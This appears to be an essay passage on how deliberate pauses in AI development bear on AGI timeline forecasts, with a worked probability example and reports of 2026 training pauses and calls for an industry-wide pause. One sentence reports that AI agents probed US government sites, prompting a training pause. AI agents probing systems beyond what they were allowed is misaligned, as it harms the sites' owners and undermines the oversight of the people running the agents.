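The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if companies and governments don't deliberately hold AI back. AI Impacts likewise tells its respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask when AGI will actually arrive, so their forecasters should allow for laws, wars and voluntary pauses. This may explain a small part of why their dates are later than the earliest forecasts.

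In 2026, pauses in AI training were no longer just hypothetical. According to OpenAI's September post "Path to Astra", the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks over the summer and held off its largest planned training run until August 28. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after agents probed US government sites. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it released GPT-6.2 later that autumn.

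A two-week pause at one company hardly changes a forecast, because its researchers can keep working on other things and its rivals don't stop. A long pause across the industry would matter much more. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30% chance that governments impose a one-year pause from January. Since the pause would rule out 2027, the overall chance is:

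70% × 60% = 42%

The forecaster's median would move into 2028, although nothing about the technology had changed.

The forecasts have helped make such a pause easier to imagine. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement in their November update, and Christiano also wants one. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, by early December Amodei had written a second essay on pacing the frontier, which set out what he thinks AI legislation should include. If governments act on these warnings and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the missed date would not count against the November forecasts, because the condition they depended on would not have held.
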